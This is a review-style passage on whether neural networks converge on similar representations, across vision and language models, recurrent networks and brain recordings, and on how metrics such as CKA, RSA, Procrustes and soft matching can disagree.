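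The captions also affect how high the scores are. On the Wikipedia pictures, calibrated CKA between vision and language rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the generated captions got longer. The original captions are shorter and less descriptive than any of these, and even language models from different families represented them less similarly. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that Gröger and colleagues, who used the original captions, could measure only part of the agreement. This objection concerns how high the scores are more than whether they rise.

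The distance results still show some similarity between vision and language models. An RSA score of 0.55 means that the models substantially agree on which pairs of pictures are farther apart than others, and the estimated 16% mismatch on shared links also suggests similarity. However, their distances do not match as precisely as a single shared representation would require.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a model that would explain most of this pattern. In this model, each input has a few attributes, such as "dog", "grass" and "running", and a network represents the input as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every network, but the weights and directions differ. The similarity between two inputs then depends mainly on how many attributes they share.

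Suppose every picture has four attributes, and each attribute has a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 that varies by network. If the directions are at right angles and there is no noise, each shared attribute adds between 0.16 and 0.36 to the similarity of two pictures. A picture that shares three attributes with the query scores at least 0.48, and one that shares a single attribute scores at most 0.36, so every network ranks the first above the second. But networks can differ on the exact similarities and on the order of pictures that share the same number of attributes with the query. In a small collection, few pictures share many attributes with the query, so the nearest neighbours are mostly the same across networks. In a collection of millions, thousands of pictures may share equally many attributes with the query, and their order differs from network to network.

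Bangachev and colleagues tested parts of this account. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into a small number of active features, on various models. The resulting features were often more alike across models than the original representations. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, as expected if models have less noisy representations of things they have seen more often. These results support the account but don't show that the shared features are the attributes of things in the world.

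They also question Gröger and colleagues' explanation for higher CKA in wider models. That explanation is based on random numbers, whereas real representations are highly structured. They also found that the representations of different inputs weren't closer to right angles in wider models. They suggest instead that wider models have more room to keep attributes apart, which makes their similarities more accurate. This could account for some real similarity between wide models. But the calibrated results don't depend on the random-number explanation, because the shuffled scores came from the models' own activations.

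Huh and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to these re-analyses. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the original paper's senior author, for discussing their disagreements openly. In remarks that the blog (Roughly) Daily reposted from a press article, Isola said that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". He added that half the field found the hypothesis obvious and half found it obviously wrong, and he seemed content with that division.

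Huh and colleagues anticipated one of the main objections in their 2024 paper. They wrote that if pictures and captions contain different information, vision and language models may align only up to a limit set by the information they share, and that this limit "might or might not be practically important". The results with long captions suggest either that it is important or that something other than missing information limits alignment. To find out which, Koepke and colleagues propose testing whether a text description can preserve enough of a picture for another model to reconstruct it. If it can, any remaining gap between vision and language models would have to come from how they organise information they both have.

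## Convergence among networks trained on the same task, and with brains

Claiming that networks trained on the same task learn alike, or that good networks resemble brains, is less ambitious than claiming that vision and language models converge. The first claim has some support, since researchers can usually stitch together networks that differ only in their random seed, and good vision models get RSA scores of 0.82 or more with each other. But neither result shows whether the networks solve their task in the same way. Small recurrent networks are simple enough for researchers to check this.

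### Different geometry, same mechanism

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of activations, called its state, from each step to the next. Some states are fixed points, where the network remains as long as the input doesn't change. If a fixed point is stable, nearby states move toward it, so a network can store a memory by settling there.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks varied in architecture, size, weight penalty, random seed and nonlinearity (ReLU or tanh). In one task, the network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep reporting the latest pulse on each. All the networks learned this task with low error, yet SVCCA and CKA grouped them by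 architecture and nonlinearity.

The researchers then compared how the networks worked. They located each network's fixed points, started the network 100 times from just beside each one, and recorded which fixed point it moved to. The resulting graphs of routes between fixed points were very similar across designs and nonlinearities. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible combination of answers, and unstable points between them that steered the state from one answer to another. The geometric scores therefore understated how much the networks' mechanisms had in common.

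The agreement was less complete on the other tasks. In one, networks had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All the designs kept the running total along a line of fixed points, but the arrangement of those points differed between ReLU and tanh networks. The simplest design used a single direction for the total, while designs with gates (units that control what the state retains) spread it over many directions. The graph comparison also works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points. On the three-channel task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they may have been the ones with a different mechanism.

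In the same study, a tanh network trained on the adding task had a higher SVCCA score with an untrained ReLU network than with a trained one. The untrained network couldn't do the task, so the score must have reflected something other than a shared solution, perhaps the inputs that both networks received.

### Searching for other solutions

If thousands of networks work in the same way, the task may have only one good solution, or training may keep finding the same one out of many. Qian and Pehlevan tried to distinguish these explanations by searching for alternatives:

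1. Train a reference network normally.
2. Set aside the part of its activity that drives the output, since any network that solves the task must have something equivalent.
3. Train a second network on the same task, with a penalty that grows the better its remaining activity can linearly predict the reference network's.
4. Train a third network with penalties for predicting either of the first two.

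They also trained 40 standard networks, with ten seeds at each of four scales for the starting weights. The tasks were versions of the adding task and the three-channel task, plus a task that required remembering an angle. On every task, the standard networks learned the solution that earlier studies had reported. On the first two tasks, each network's activity predicted the others' almost perfectly.

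The penalised networks stored information in oscillating activity instead of at stable fixed points. On the three-channel task, one network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight answers, and another had an unstable fixed point for each. So the mechanism that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in nearly all their networks is not the only one that works.

The alternatives usually performed somewhat worse under the training conditions, so this isn't clear evidence that equally good solutions differ. But some did better in conditions they weren't trained on. On the adding task, one alternative moderately outperformed the standard networks when the input was very noisy, and also handled longer trials.

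The claim that networks trained in the usual way on the same simple task reach similar solutions still holds, but the stronger claim that the task itself requires those solutions is false for these three tasks. Adding more seeds to a study can't determine whether a task requires a particular solution, because all the seeds share whatever bias the training method has. This is a particular problem for comparisons with brains, which presumably learn by other methods. Qian and Pehlevan cite a study in which a large population of trained networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings.

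### When a hard task leaves little choice

All three tasks were simple, and a harder task might rule out the alternatives. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called this idea the contravariance principle. It holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike. Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems, including the one mentioned earlier, that if two networks match linearly in adjacent layers, their neurons must match one for one.

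In the theorem, a task's difficulty for a layer is m, the smallest number of neurons that a network of the same design can use there and still reach a given accuracy. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input is positive for some data and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. In a layer of d neurons, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d have a match. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, that means at least 60% if the task requires 600 neurons, but only 5% if it requires 50.

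The proof relies on a ReLU neuron's response bending where its input crosses zero. In the earlier example, network A has neurons for height and width, measured from their averages, and network B has neurons for their sum and difference. Before the ReLU, each layer is a linear map of the other. After it, A's responses bend where height or width is zero, and B's bend where the sum or difference is zero. A linear map can't move a bend, so if the next layer uses these neurons, the networks can't also match after the ReLU. If two networks match both before and after the ReLU, their neurons' responses must bend in the same places, so the neurons respond to the same features.

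A further theorem requires a match in only one layer instead of two adjacent ones. If two networks match linearly at a late layer, and no layer between there and the start contains redundant neurons, the match spreads backwards one layer at a time. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The theorem holds for all weights except a set that randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of belonging to.

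Real networks never match exactly, and the version of the theorem for approximate matches is much weaker. The share of neurons that match with an accuracy of at least θ is no less than

1 − e² × (L₁² × L₂² × …) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

Here e is the mismatch at the late layer, and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow going back one layer. Suppose e is 0.1, each layer has 1,000 neurons, θ is 0.9 and every L is 2. One layer back, at least 99.6% of the neurons must match. Five layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated L for real networks.

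They also acknowledge that nobody knows how close real networks and brains are to minimal. They argue that networks probably use a good share of their neurons, because larger models keep getting better. But the large image classifiers with a block structure had layers that researchers could delete with little effect on accuracy, so at least some networks are far from minimal. Training might also favour the rare weights for which zippering fails, though they see no reason to expect this. In support of the theory, they cite experiments in which recurrent networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics across seeds. It is still undecided whether hard tasks *force* networks to converge. Even if they do, the claim applies to networks that solve the same task, so it wouldn't explain agreement between vision and language models.

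### Why CKA and RSA can miss this alignment

The theorems determine which features the neurons respond to, but not how many neurons respond to each. Suppose network A has one neuron for height and one for width, while network B has nine identical neurons for height and one for width. A linear map can convert either network's responses exactly into the other's, yet their CKA is only 0.78. The square and the rectangle have the same score, because nine copies of a neuron have as much total variance as one neuron with its responses stretched threefold. The copies also change RSA, because they increase the distances between inputs that differ in height.

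Yamins and Nayebi show that a network's similarity table is the sum of a core part, which the task determines, and a part that comes from differences irrelevant to the task, such as extra copies of features. The second part can dominate, which explains why CKA between two networks with the same function can tend to 0 until researchers remove the redundant features. Recording from brains creates a similar problem when the electrodes pick up many cells of one type and few of another, which affects the table much as extra copies do.

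Linear regression ignores copies and scale, so Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that it should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA does among networks that perform a hard task well. But CKA tracked behaviour much better than linear regression did among the networks that Bo and colleagues compared. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the theory doesn't apply to many of those networks because they were untrained or performed poorly. That defence is reasonable, but the prediction still needs to be tested only on networks that perform well.

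### Matching individual neurons

Neuron-matching scores test for shared neurons directly. Unlike CKA, RSA and Procrustes, they don't allow rotation, only reordering. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended the idea to layers of different widths:

soft matching = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ × (correlation of neuron i in A with neuron j in B)

The table P lists how much of each neuron in A is paired with each neuron in B. Every neuron in A has the same total weight, and so does every neuron in B. For layers of equal width, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. In the example with sums and differences, it is 0.71, whereas CKA and the Procrustes overlap are both 1.

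The equal totals also prevent another way that width can inflate scores. A simpler score pairs each neuron in the first layer with its best match in the second, even if other neurons have the same match. Suppose layers X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and a wider layer Z contains copies of all six. The simpler score is 0 for X with Y, but 1 for either of them with Z. Soft matching gives 0.5 for each comparison with Z.

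Khosla and Williams tested whether trained networks share individual neurons by gradually rotating one network's activations and recomputing the similarity score. The score fell as the rotation increased, in early and late layers, for networks with different seeds, for two different designs, and for networks trained on different sets of photographs. If the networks shared only their geometry, the original axes would be no better than random ones, and rotation would make no difference on average. Because rotation leaves width and sample size unchanged, it also provides a fair baseline for the similarity that arises by chance.

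In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) extended such comparisons to dozens of vision models. According to Yamins and Nayebi's summary, the neuron-matching scores were meaningfully above chance, and early layers still tended to match early layers and late layers late ones. Vision Transformers were an exception. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the tests measured the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, when they should have measured the neurons inside each layer. Their theory predicts shared axes among those neurons but none in the residual stream.

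Networks therefore share their axes more than chance would produce, but don't have the same set of neurons. Rotation-invariant scores can miss differences at the level of individual neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained two groups of networks on handwritten digits and used an additional training objective to change how the neurons in one group were organised. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores didn't change significantly, although the groups differed in their wiring and in which parts of the input influenced their answers.

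### Fitting noise to brain recordings

Whether networks resemble brains matters for AI alignment as well as neuroscience. *Do deep neural networks have brain like representations*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, connects this question to the problem of locating human concepts inside an AI system. It also found considerable disagreement about how to measure the resemblance.

One reason for the disagreement is that nobody knows what counts as a high score. Cloos and colleagues looked for a threshold by adjusting random noise until it resembled recordings from monkeys. For each similarity measure, they noted the score at which a decoder could extract 90% as much task information from the noise as from the real recording. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys judging coloured moving dots, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also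 depended on the recording. An angular Procrustes score of just over 0.5 was enough for that dataset, but more than 0.8 was needed in a similar experiment on another brain area.

For some combinations of score and recording, no value was high enough. The recording on which CKA failed this way came from that second brain area, and ordinary linear regression failed there too. Testing the regression on conditions it hadn't been fitted to didn't always solve the problem.

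Procrustes was the strictest score. When Cloos and colleagues optimised pairs of scores together on this dataset, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed an even higher score for ordinary linear regression, but a regression score of 0.9 was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Scores for regression with a penalty, tested on new conditions, could vary independently of the Procrustes score.

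This method finds the easiest way to raise a score, but training a network to recognise objects doesn't reward it for raising that score. The results are more directly relevant when researchers train networks to match neural recordings. Murphy and colleagues mention one such project, which rewarded a network for high CKA with neural data. The training made the network more resistant to deliberately misleading images, but a high CKA alone wouldn't show that the network had learned what the neurons encode.

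### Rankings that change with the score

The choice of metric can also change which models rank as most brain-like, so scores are less useful even for comparisons that need no threshold. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks of several designs with two monkey recordings. The networks' ranking depended on the metric, as did whether most of them did better than simple baselines. Yamins and Nayebi cite a larger comparison in which models' regression and RSA scores correlated at 0.73, regression and CKA scores at 0.67, and RSA and CKA scores at 0.64. At a correlation of 0.64, one score accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

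Such differences affect whether better models appear more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews the evidence for image classifiers. On Brain-Score, similarity to the brain rises with accuracy and then levels off. One study that used RSA found that more complex models were less similar to human brain activity, and another found that larger models were no closer to people's judgements of similarity.

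Stricter scores tend to separate models more clearly. Khosla and Williams compared four object-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. Linear regression gave similar rankings for three visual pathways, including two that neuroscientists don't usually associate with recognising objects. Soft matching gave higher scores to the pathway usually associated with object recognition, and within that pathway it rated convolutional networks above Transformers. This is encouraging, but each voxel in a scan covers a great many neurons, so a match between a voxel and an artificial neuron doesn't show that the artificial neuron matches any single neuron in the brain.

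Choosing a similarity score because it separates models most sharply is also risky, since that choice partly assumes the models have not converged. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that stricter scores were better at telling families of models apart, but acknowledged that different families may sometimes really converge.

### Brains as the standard for comparison

One way to interpret a model's score is to compare it with the score of another brain. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should resemble a brain as closely as brains resemble each other. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to 47 vision models, using brain scans of ten people who watched about 1,100 short videos.

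With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual region. This comparison doesn't establish full convergence, because noise in both people's recordings lowers the score between them, while a model's activations contain no noise. Predicting one person's activity from the average of the other nine reduces the noise and sets a substantially higher standard. With RSA, the models showed no similar sign of reaching the limit. Under both measures, models with very different designs and training often scored too close to the best one to rank reliably.

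Höfling and colleagues then added a test that uses a profile of scores instead of a single score. They compared one region of a person's brain with every visual region of another person's. The primary visual cortex, for example, should score high with other early regions and lower with regions that process more complex features. Each region had a distinctive profile that was consistent across people. A model layer that resembles a region should have the same profile, but no model matched the profiles as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores, matched the profiles poorly for most regions.

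There is still good evidence that training makes networks more like brains. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human inferior temporal cortex than untrained ones, so the untrained networks accounted for almost two thirds as much as the trained ones. Reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124%, which suggests that networks learn many of the right features but in the wrong proportions.

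*Universal dimensions of visual representation* found that the dimensions many networks share also tend to be the ones that resemble activity in visual cortex. The pattern appeared in every layer. It also held under one-to-one matching, so it doesn't depend on the flexibility of regression.

The evidence therefore still supports the claim that trained vision networks resemble the visual cortex more than untrained ones do. The claim that better networks are more brain-like holds only in a weaker form, because the trend levels off under one score and disappears or reverses under others. It is undecided whether the best models also compute the way the brain does. Höfling and colleagues suspect that much of the similarity reflects the regularities of natural scenes, which any good visual system would pick up, and that networks and brains may use this common basis differently.
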